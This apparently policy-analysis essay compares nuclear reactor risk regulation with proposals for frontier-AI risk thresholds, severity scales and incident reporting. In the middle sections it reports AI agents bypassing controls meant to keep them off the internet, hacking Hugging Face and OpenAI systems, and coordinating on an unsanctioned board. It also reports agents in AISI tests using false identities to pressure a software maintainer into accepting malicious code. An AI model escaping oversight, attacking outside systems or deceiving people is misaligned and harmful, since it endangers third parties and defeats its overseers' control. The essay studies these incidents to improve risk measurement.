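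They want each capability threshold paired with a safeguard requirement, and a risk model showing that safeguards of that strength keep the risk within the tolerance. OpenAI's framework has capability thresholds and a procedure for choosing safeguard requirements, but it doesn't state a risk tolerance that a risk model could use to test them.

The main objection to such scoring is that it grades documents rather than behaviour, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would not have raised its score, because no published threshold required it. A company could also gain points by announcing that it accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, even if it could not estimate that chance. The scores record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. AI is also a young industry,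 so comparing it with nuclear power may be unfair, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

The objection is a good reason not to read the scores as a ranking of the companies' safety. It is a weaker objection to the finding on risk tolerance, because outsiders have little besides the documents to judge by, and California can fine a company only for breaking its written commitments. The overall scores are now out of date, since Anthropic replaced its policy two months after SaferAI published them.

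### Proposals for common thresholds

By 1 December 2026, OpenAI was asking for shared thresholds for all AI companies. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. For the first limit, Altman and Brockman suggested criteria based on how well people can monitor the model. They left open who would enforce the limits.

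OpenAI favours using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests to decide where the limits fall. Perplexity is a single number that can track progress between models, and it doesn't depend on a committee's view of what "many hardened systems" means. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI published come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

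Perplexity is also only distantly related to harm. To justify a limit on perplexity, someone would first have to link a model's score to the harm the model could do, as the Surry study did for core damage.

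## Which event could serve AI as core damage serves reactors?

Perplexity is a property of a model, so nobody can count how often it happens. A limit like the NRC's needs an event. Core damage works because many accidents lead to it, engineers can calculate its frequency, and they know roughly how much harm it would do at a large water-cooled reactor. An AI reference event would have to pass similar tests:

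1. Do many of the ways AI could cause severe harm pass through it?
2. Does anyone know how likely severe harm is once it has happened?
3. Can analysts estimate how often it happens?
4. Would independent observers agree that it had happened?
5. Is it hard to avoid on paper? A developer shouldn't be able to lower the count by rewriting a definition while the danger stays the same.

Even core damage fails the last test at reactors with coated-particle fuel, because its frequency there depends on how many failed coatings engineers decide to count as damage.

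| Event | Many paths? | Link to harm known? | Frequency estimable? | Observers agree? | Hard to avoid on paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gains a dangerous capability | Yes | No | No, it happens once per model | Mostly | Partly |
| Safeguards fail against a determined user | Misuse only | No | Per attempt, in tests | Yes, in tests | No |
| An agent acts on outside systems without authorisation | Mainly loss of control | No | Per run, in tests | Mostly | Depends on the definition |
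| Someone steals the model's weights | Some | No | Poorly | Only if somebody notices | No |
| An attack that AI enabled succeeds | Mainly misuse | Partly | For cyberattacks, not biology | On the attack, often not on AI's role | Mostly |
| Harm exceeds a legal figure | All severe harm | Yes, it is the harm | No, too rare | On the harm, often not on AI's role | Mostly |

None of the six events passes every test. Testers can observe the early events fairly easily, but nobody knows how much harm would follow from them. The late events are harmful in themselves or close to it, but the worst of them are very rare, and people will argue about whether AI caused them.

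### Capabilities, safeguards and stolen weights

Developers already base their thresholds on dangerous capabilities, and testers can observe when a model has one. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on simulated multi-step attacks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

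A model gains an ability once and then keeps it, so a yearly frequency for that event means little. In a reactor, the closest equivalent to a model's capability is the amount of fuel, which is a hazard rather than an accident. The NRC's proposed Part 57 limits the amount of fuel directly, and a limit on capability could work the same way.

Capability is also only loosely linked to harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) accept that capability tests are relatively simple, but like Touzet and colleagues, they want developers to consider the attackers also. They warn, too, that testers may miss a danger if a model's abilities are very uneven.

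The failure of a safeguard is more like an accident. A tester could give 50 skilled people 40 hours each to get dangerous instructions out of a model and count how many succeed, which gives a probability per attempt. To get a yearly frequency, the developer would also need to know how many people make a serious attempt each year, and it may never learn of the ones who succeed. The developer could also lower the measured probability without improving the safeguard, by defining a determined user as someone who tries for four hours instead of 40.

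Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could lead to many kinds of harm because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. But the theft rate would be a flawed measure of risk. Plenty of misuse needs no theft, and the developer may not notice a theft because copying a file leaves the original in place. A developer could also guarantee a theft rate of zero by publishing the weights, which would let anyone run the model without those safeguards.

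### Completed attacks and harm above a legal figure

A successful attack is much closer to the harm that people care about, and analysts may be able to estimate the frequency of successful cyberattacks. Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity one of the best areas for numerical estimates, since organisations already report many attacks, which gives a baseline. The researchers also expect AI to exploit weak systems before hardened ones, so analysts should see many minor attacks before a major one. In biology, analysts have no such series of small cases to learn from.

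It is often hard to establish whether AI enabled an attack. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines one case in which Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The accused already knew some toxicology, and nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. If police found a chatbot transcript on a suspect's laptop, they would still have to decide whether the suspect would have managed without the chatbot.

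A legal figure for harm, such as California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, has the most certain link to harm because it measures harm directly. It has the same weakness as counting deaths near a reactor, since a developer whose models have never contributed to 50 deaths may be very careful or may have been lucky so far. Gomez and colleagues also point out that California's law refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related ones. Ten linked attacks that each killed ten people might therefore never meet the threshold.

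### Misuse and loss of control

Sabotage and a burst pipe are very different causes of a reactor accident, but both usually have to damage the core before they can seriously harm the public. AI misuse and loss of control share no such stage between capability and harm.

In misuse, a person wants the harm and the model helps. A count of agents exceeding their instructions would miss crimes in which the agent did exactly what the criminal asked. In loss of control, nobody asked for the harm. The user may be a trusted researcher who never tried to get past a filter, so a count of safeguards failing against determined users would miss the harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) draws the same contrast between people who deliberately misuse public models and capable agents that exceed their scope inside a laboratory.

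Setting a separate limit for each kind of event would be safer than setting one limit on the total. Suppose successful misuse attempts fall from 100 to 50 a year while unauthorised agent actions rise from 10 to 40. The total falls from 110 to 90, but the danger may have grown if the agent actions are more likely to end badly. The NRC also uses two events, core damage and large early release, but they are successive stages of the same accident. The two AI events would measure different dangers, so a good result on one would not justify relaxing the limit on the other.

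### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the incident on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and spent six days at OpenAI.

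The attack is a clear case of agents acting on outside systems without authorisation. It was not a failure of safeguards against a determined user, because no user wanted the attack and OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards. A developer whose only reference event was successful misuse would therefore not have recorded it.

The incident also shows that observers can agree that something happened and still disagree about how many events to count. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Under a limit of ten events a year, OpenAI would be well inside the limit if this was one event, but at 70 times the limit if each attacking agent counted as an event. Gomez and colleagues cite a sensible rule from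 an EU regulation, which requires financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. Under that rule, the number of agents would count toward the event's severity rather than its frequency.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's incident later that month provides an actual rate. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, or about 8 percent, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

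The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 percent |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 percent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 percent |

Treating the runs as independent gives the 8 percent a usual statistical margin of roughly 4 to 14 percent. The true margin is wider because the runs were linked, like two generators sharing a contaminated fuel tank. One agent left messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used.

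What the agents had permission to do is also debatable. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Some prompts contained mistakes that made the agent believe it could only succeed by going beyond the task, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. A developer with similar results might argue that its agents had not broken any instructions. It could also write broader permissions before the next test and report a lower rate.

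A better definition would depend on whether the owner of the outside system had consented, because a developer can't consent on the owner's behalf. The owner can also help confirm what happened. GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

### From an 8 percent rate to severe harm

AISI could measure the rate because it chose the task, fixed the number of runs and kept records of what each agent did. Another laboratory with the same models could repeat the test.

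The chance that an unsanctioned action ends in severe harm is much harder to measure. AISI found no harm in ten runs, but even if a quarter of such runs led to harm, ten runs would still show none about 6 percent of the time. The good outcomes also depended on particular people, including the maintainer who refused the code and a member of the public who opened suspicious code in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

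More runs of the same kind would not solve this, because testers have to stop an agent before it does serious damage and so can't observe how often it would have done it. Nuclear analysts can't cause meltdowns to measure the harm either, but they can calculate how radioactive material spreads and what a dose does to the body. An AI analyst would have to predict which systems an agent would attack next, how quickly defenders would notice, and whether the agent would stop.

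Suppose agents perform a million comparable tasks a year and 8 percent, or 80,000, involve an unsanctioned action. If one in a million of those 80,000 led to a catastrophe, there would be one about every 12 years on average. If the chance were one in a billion, there would be one every 12,500 years. Nobody has the evidence to choose between those two probabilities. The 8 percent may not apply outside the test either, since AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

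### How the NRC rates near misses

The NRC faces a milder version of this problem, so it studies *precursors*, events that could have led to core damage but didn't. Lewis's review group recommended this in 1978, and the NRC set up its programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

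The analyst treats whatever went wrong as certain and asks how likely the rest of the accident was. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives two measures:

- **Conditional core damage probability** applies when an initiating event has happened, such as a loss of grid power. It is the chance that core damage would have followed.
- **Increase in core damage probability** applies when equipment was broken or missing but nothing triggered an accident. It is the extra chance of core damage during the time the plant was exposed.

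In the hypothetical reactor with two backup generators, the chance of core damage once the grid has failed is 1.4 in 1,000, counting both independent failures and a shared cause. If one generator then fails to start, the chance rises to about 7 in 100. This is the chance that both generators fail, 0.0014, divided by the chance that a given generator fails for either reason, about 0.021. It is higher than the other generator's independent failure rate of 2 in 100 because the first failure makes a shared cause more likely.

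Suppose one generator was broken for three months and the grid never failed. The plant's chance of core damage over those months was still about 2.5 in 10,000 higher than normal, and the NRC would count that increase too.

An event is a precursor if the probability that it leads to core damage is at least 1 in a million (the threshold is higher for some initiating events), and a *significant* precursor if that probability is at least 1 in 1,000. At the Catawba plant in 1996, a storm cut off grid power and a faulty breaker kept one of the backup generators from supplying its circuits for almost two and a half hours. The NRC estimated the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000. Its estimate was 6 in 1,000 for the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, where operators had found cracks and other damage at the top of the reactor vessel, and weaknesses in the emergency cooling.

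Operators are legally required to report certain events, most of which turn out to be minor. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes 165 reports, of which analysts screened out 141 and examined 24. They identified ten precursors that year, including one from an inspection rather than a report. From 1969 to 2005, only 262 of 63,005 events and conditions passed the 1 in a million threshold, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*.

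Rating events by risk matters more than counting them. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. A regulator who only counted precursors would have given those two no more weight than the rest.

Weaknesses in the NRC's plant models also affect the ratings. Most of the models still leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. Each analysis that finds a precursor goes to a second analyst, to managers and then to the plant's operator for a 30-day review.

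### What an AI version would need

Before July, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Warnings look clearer in hindsight, but a programme like the NRC's would have required somebody to rate each of these precursors at the time.

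To do that for AI, a regulator would first need reports of near misses. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires such reports. Under California's SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the EU's AI Act also mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. SB 53 makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but AISI's agents tried to deceive outsiders, so the exception might not have covered them.

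Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the developer is usually the first to see a theft or a dangerous answer but can't see what somebody does with it afterwards. A rule that applies only after harm is confirmed therefore depends on information the developer doesn't have. Developers also have the least incentive to report voluntarily.

Investigators would also need good access. METR wants them to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI asked the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to look only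 at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators limited to that week couldn't properly rate earlier warning signs.

The hardest part would be the risk model. NRC analysts start from an existing event tree for the plant and change the branches that failed. For AISI's most serious case, a simple tree might ask whether a reviewer approves the malicious code, whether it spreads to important systems, and whether it then causes severe harm. With chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the near miss would rate 1 in 100,000. But if each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the rating could be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100. The NRC wouldn't count an event at the low end of that range as a precursor, but would consider one at the high end very serious.

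Researchers could narrow some of these ranges. With the agreement of software projects, they could submit harmless test code that looks malicious and count how often reviewers let it through. The ranges for the later branches would remain guesses for longer.

Caputo and colleagues suggest a cruder scale for risks that nobody can quantify. Experts would describe a harmful scenario in advance, with the top tier reserved for the full scenario and lower tiers for parts of it. This would at least make ratings more consistent than they are now. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". That may well be right, but it is a personal judgement, and another expert couldn't use it to check whether a later incident was better or worse.

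### The April 2026 escalation framework

Gomez and colleagues have tried to make such judgements more systematic with a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They assessed it against the laws as of April 2026. An assessor works through eight criteria in order.

The first two remove incidents that AI didn't help to cause, or that existing rules exclude, such as military uses. The third escalates three kinds of incident even before any harm occurs: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. Gomez and colleagues compare this to the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. For other incidents, the assessor checks whether they belong to a pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether it is spreading across borders,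 and whether it is irreversible. The last criterion catches near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

They tried the framework on ten incidents:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage that used Claude; sexual deepfakes produced in large numbers with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; propaganda sites that targeted AI training data |
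| Alert: share information or offer support (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
| Discard: no international response (3) | The alleged ricin plot; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a violent user |

The three immediate triggers are useful candidates for reference events because a developer could observe them before anyone is hurt. But Gomez and colleagues chose them partly because severe harm is likely to follow, and they did not calculate how likely. Governments can use the triggers to decide which incidents to respond to, but the triggers do not include a limit on how many incidents a developer may have before it must stop releasing models.

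The ten results depend heavily on judgement, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. On the numerical severity scale, the deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored three in several categories and no higher in any, and the scale has no rule for combining scores. Both were escalated only because the assessors judged many small harms as a group. The ten cases also have no independently established correct answers, so agreement between the framework and its designers' expectations is weak evidence that it works.

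The July incidents would have been a harder test. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as loss of developer control and go straight to escalation. AISI's case is less clear, because its agents had internet access by design and never broke out of their test environment. Of the ten cases, the one most similar to AISI's, in which an agent targeted a maintainer, received only an alert.

Some harms don't fit any reference event because they don't occur as separate incidents that can be counted. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm of this kind is always crossing borders. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers monitor its rate and report an abnormal rise, much as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure. Anthropic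 tracks "disempowerment potential" in its conversations, which overlaps with OpenAI's categories but isn't the same, so nobody can yet combine the two companies' figures into a common baseline.

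## How should severity be measured when people disagree about the harm?

Anyone who limits how often an AI catastrophe may happen also has to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while a large expert survey led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set it at more than a million deaths. A limit of once in 1,000 years might be strict for an event that kills 51 people but reckless for one that kills a million.

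### From 50 deaths to 800 million

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

An earlier draft of California's law set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law halves that number but leaves out "scheme, or course of conduct", wording under which linked attacks would probably have counted together.

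New York made the same reduction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original threshold as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced this with California's definition almost word for word, but added that a fall in share value does not count as damage. A cyberattack that wiped $5 billion off a company's market value would therefore not meet the threshold through that loss alone.

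OpenAI defines severity differently in two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the laws, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses for its own decisions, starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An event that killed 500 people would therefore exceed the first threshold but not count as "severe harm" under the second. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar threshold but specified only "many individuals" for deaths and severe harm. The figures may change again, since OpenAI is revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

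The MIT figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The paper defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues point out that an earlier forecasting tournament used 800 million deaths, so two surveys can both report a "probability of catastrophe" for very different events.

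### What the figures imply about the value of a life

Each definition pairs a number of people with a sum of money. If the two are equally bad, dividing the money by the people gives an implied value for one death:

| Definition | People | Money | Implied value of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
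| RAISE Act before amendment | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $20 million to $450 million |
| MIT study | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

(The range for OpenAI takes "thousands" as 2,000 to 9,000 people and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion to $900 billion.)

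Governments already put a price on preventing deaths to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. They use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used about $13 million for 2023. The NRC advisory committee's 1980 figures of $1 million per cancer death and $5 million per early death are roughly $4 million and $20 million in today's prices.

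The two state laws are therefore close to ordinary government practice, at least if all the casualties are deaths. But they count a serious injury the same as a death, so their figures also imply a value of $20 million for each serious injury, which is hard to defend.

The MIT scale treats a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. The Department of Transportation's figure is $13 million a death, about 130 times higher, which would make a million deaths equivalent to $13 trillion. On the MIT scale, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would be catastrophic, while a pandemic that killed 900,000 people would be one level lower.

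The mismatch partly comes from how the scale is built. "Substantial" harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, and "severe" harm starts at about 100 casualties or $100 million, so both levels imply about $1 million a death. From "severe" to "catastrophic", the number of deaths rises 10,000-fold but the financial loss rises only 1,000-fold. The gap was wider when Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 a death. They raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

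The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold, so a surveyed expert who expects a catastrophe may be thinking mainly of money. Saeri and colleagues accept that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm, perhaps because it was easy to quantify.

A lawyer could reply that it is a mistake to divide one figure by the other. The definitions join the two with "or", which creates two separate triggers and no exchange rate. California's lawmakers may have thought that either event was serious enough to warrant the state's attention. They never claimed that they would give up 50 lives to save $1 billion, and nobody who applies the law has to convert one into the other.

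That reply works for a law that only defines which risks a company must write about, but it works less well once someone attaches a frequency limit to the definition. If a regulator allows an event that meets either figure no more than once in 10,000 years, it treats 51 deaths and a loss of just over $1 billion as equally bad, even if it didn't intend to. A developer would get the same credit for a safeguard against either one.

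Separate triggers also miss some events that combine casualties with property damage. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, while one that killed 51 people and damaged nothing would meet the first. A lawmaker could fix this by adding the fractions, so that 40 out of 50 and $900 million out of $1 billion make 1.7, above the limit of 1. But the addition only makes sense if 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage are equivalent, so it still requires an exchange rate between the two.

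### Harm that nobody can count in deaths or dollars

A model that copied itself to outside servers and could no longer be shut down would alarm most people, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. SB 53 lists evading a developer's control as one of the ways a catastrophe can happen, but it also requires foreseeable harm of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A rigged election, which may kill nobody and destroy no property, would have to meet the same threshold.

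OpenAI's legal framework goes further and covers "harmful manipulation", including interference in elections. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. The framework has three tiers for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks may be better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. That is plausible, since the effect of an influence campaign depends on who runs it and who sees it. But relying on monitoring leaves OpenAI without a level of manipulation at which it would hold a model back.

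Slow harm is also easy to leave out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a harm only if people would feel it at once or could not remedy it. If a chatbot gradually made a million people more isolated over five years, the harm might be very large, but the framework would not track it because people would not feel it at once and could in principle still remedy it. The laws would exclude it too, because they require a single incident.

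### Five-level severity scales

One way to include these harms is to describe them in words and give each description a level. Saeri and colleagues did this for ten areas of harm, using a scale adapted from work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and by the researcher Simon Mylius. Three of the ten areas show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
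|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Less than $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
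| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy.

The scale includes harms to rights and institutions, which a count of deaths leaves out. But some of the harms it puts on the same level are hard to accept as equivalent. Election interference is level with a loss of $10,000, and an authoritarian takeover with a loss of $100 million. Saeri and colleagues warn about this problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They think a separate expert study would be needed to settle the levels. The scale also has a gap, because a loss of $50 billion falls between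 levels 4 and 5.

A severity scale tends to undercount harms that have no column of their own. The survey by Saeri and colleagues covered the welfare of AI systems but had no column for it, so they told experts to adapt the one for human and civil rights. Many experts found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts. They warn that the low ratings do not mean the experts considered the issue unimportant. The scale probably also undercounts harm to animals, which has no column either.

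The next difficulty is combining the levels, since most incidents cause several kinds of harm. Adding the scores can rank a mild incident as worse than a catastrophic one. Suppose an attack kills 2 million people, which scores 5, and does negligible harm in the other nine areas, which score 1 each. Its total is 14. An incident that does minor harm in all ten areas, with some injuries but no deaths, scores 2 in each and totals 20, so it ranks as worse than the attack.

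The severity levels rank harms but don't show how much worse one is than another. Going from level 2 to level 3 might mean one more death, while going from level 4 to level 5 might mean a million more. Adding the scores treats those steps as equal.

Averaging over probabilities causes the same problem. A risk that is certain to be "substantial" has an average severity of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. If the catastrophe kills people, the expected number of deaths is below 100 for the first risk and above 500,000 for the second. In the MIT results, three risks tied at an average of 3.49 even though the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe ranged from 16.6 to 21.5 percent.

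An assessor could use only the highest score, so that the attack with 2 million deaths gets a 5 and the minor incident a 2. This is safer than adding the scores, but an incident that is severe in one area gets the same 4 as one that is severe in all ten.

It is probably better to keep the scores separate. The NRC has separate health objectives for prompt deaths and cancer deaths. An AI regulator could similarly set one limit for deaths, another for financial loss and a third for damage to elections, and require developers to stay within all three. Nobody would then have to decide how many deaths are as bad as a rigged election. The regulator would still have to choose each limit, though, and setting a very strict limit on one harm and a loose limit on another would reveal much the same judgement.

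### How much must the AI have contributed?

People will also disagree about whether a harm belongs to AI at all. Under SB 53, it is enough for the model to "materially contribute", and the law's list of definitions doesn't explain how much that is. The harm must also come from one of three kinds of conduct:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
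- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight could exclude many cases. For example, a cyberattack that caused $5 billion of damage might not meet the definition if a criminal personally directed the model through every stage.

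New York's original bill had a narrower test of causation. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The amended act uses California's "materially contribute" test and makes clear that a developer may argue that someone or something else was responsible.

The choice of test can greatly change the count. Suppose 100 groups attempt an attack each year, and each success kills 60 people. Without AI, 30 groups would succeed, but 40 do with help from a model.

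- If every attack in which the model helped materially counts, the total may be as high as 40.
- If an attack counts only when it would more likely than not have failed without the model, the total is zero. The model made the difference in 10 of the 40 successes, so for any particular attack the chance that it mattered is only 25 percent.
- If an analyst compares the number of attacks with and without the model, the answer is 10.

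Only the comparison gives the true increase, which is 600 deaths a year. Cancer deaths near a reactor pose the same difficulty, because nobody can tell which deaths the plant caused, but the plant may still raise the total. The comparison best suits a limit on frequency, which doesn't require anyone to assign blame for a particular attack. A court or investigator dealing with one attack can't use the comparison that way, so a contribution test makes more sense there.

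The comparison needs a baseline, which becomes harder to observe once most attackers have AI. OpenAI fixes its baseline at the tools available in 2021. California's lawmakers did something similar by excluding information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't escape responsibility by showing that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer.

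Dividing the harm between companies would give them another way to stay below a threshold. If attackers used one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the code, and 60 people died, splitting the deaths equally would assign 30 to each company, which is below California's figure. Under a contribution test, all 60 deaths can count toward each company's total.

### Extinction and unbounded severity

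Every measure so far requires harm to have a size. Extinction may not have one, which is a particular problem for a regulator who multiplies probability by severity.

Suppose the regulator allows a model to cause one expected death a year. An event that kills a million people may then happen once in a million years. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the limit would be once in 8 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. Many people also think extinction would be worse than 8 billion deaths, because nobody would be born afterwards. If no number is large enough for that loss, severity is unbounded:

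expected harm = probability × severity

If a harm's severity is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected harm infinite, so the model fails whatever the limit is. No developer could pass, because nobody can prove that a probability is exactly zero.

The test also stops being useful for comparing options. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing extinction and a model with a 1 in a billion chance both have infinite expected harm, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer one. Refusing to release a model fails the test too if there is any chance the model would have prevented extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic.

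Several critics argued in 2026 that talk of extinction was already having this effect on policy. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that such talk "distorts the arithmetic", because almost any sacrifice looks tolerable next to the end of humanity. It says that the severity of a harm is little guide to its probability, and that probability should decide the matter. Its model is the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not produce energy faster than the air would lose it, and the Trinity test went ahead three years later.

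The article is right that a terrible outcome isn't more likely because it is terrible. But severity can affect how low the probability has to be, and how much evidence people should want, before they go ahead. The 1942 scientists treated the possibility that the atmosphere would burn as something to rule out before the test, without waiting for extraordinary evidence that it would happen. They could do so because they had a physical theory that applied to the question. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a much more capable model would do.

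Much of the dispute is therefore about who has to produce the evidence. The article puts most of the burden on the people who warn of catastrophe. In reactor licensing, by contrast, the burden is on the company, which has to show the NRC that its plant is safe.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal, the Breakthrough Institute's magazine, argues against using extinction as the standard for severity. It discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that looked for ways AI could cause extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as a way because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though a war might still kill hundreds of millions or even billions. A regulator who counted only extinction would give that war a severity of zero. The essay calls for more attention to plausible catastrophes, such as people using AI to make weapons, and less to far-fetched extinction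 scenarios.

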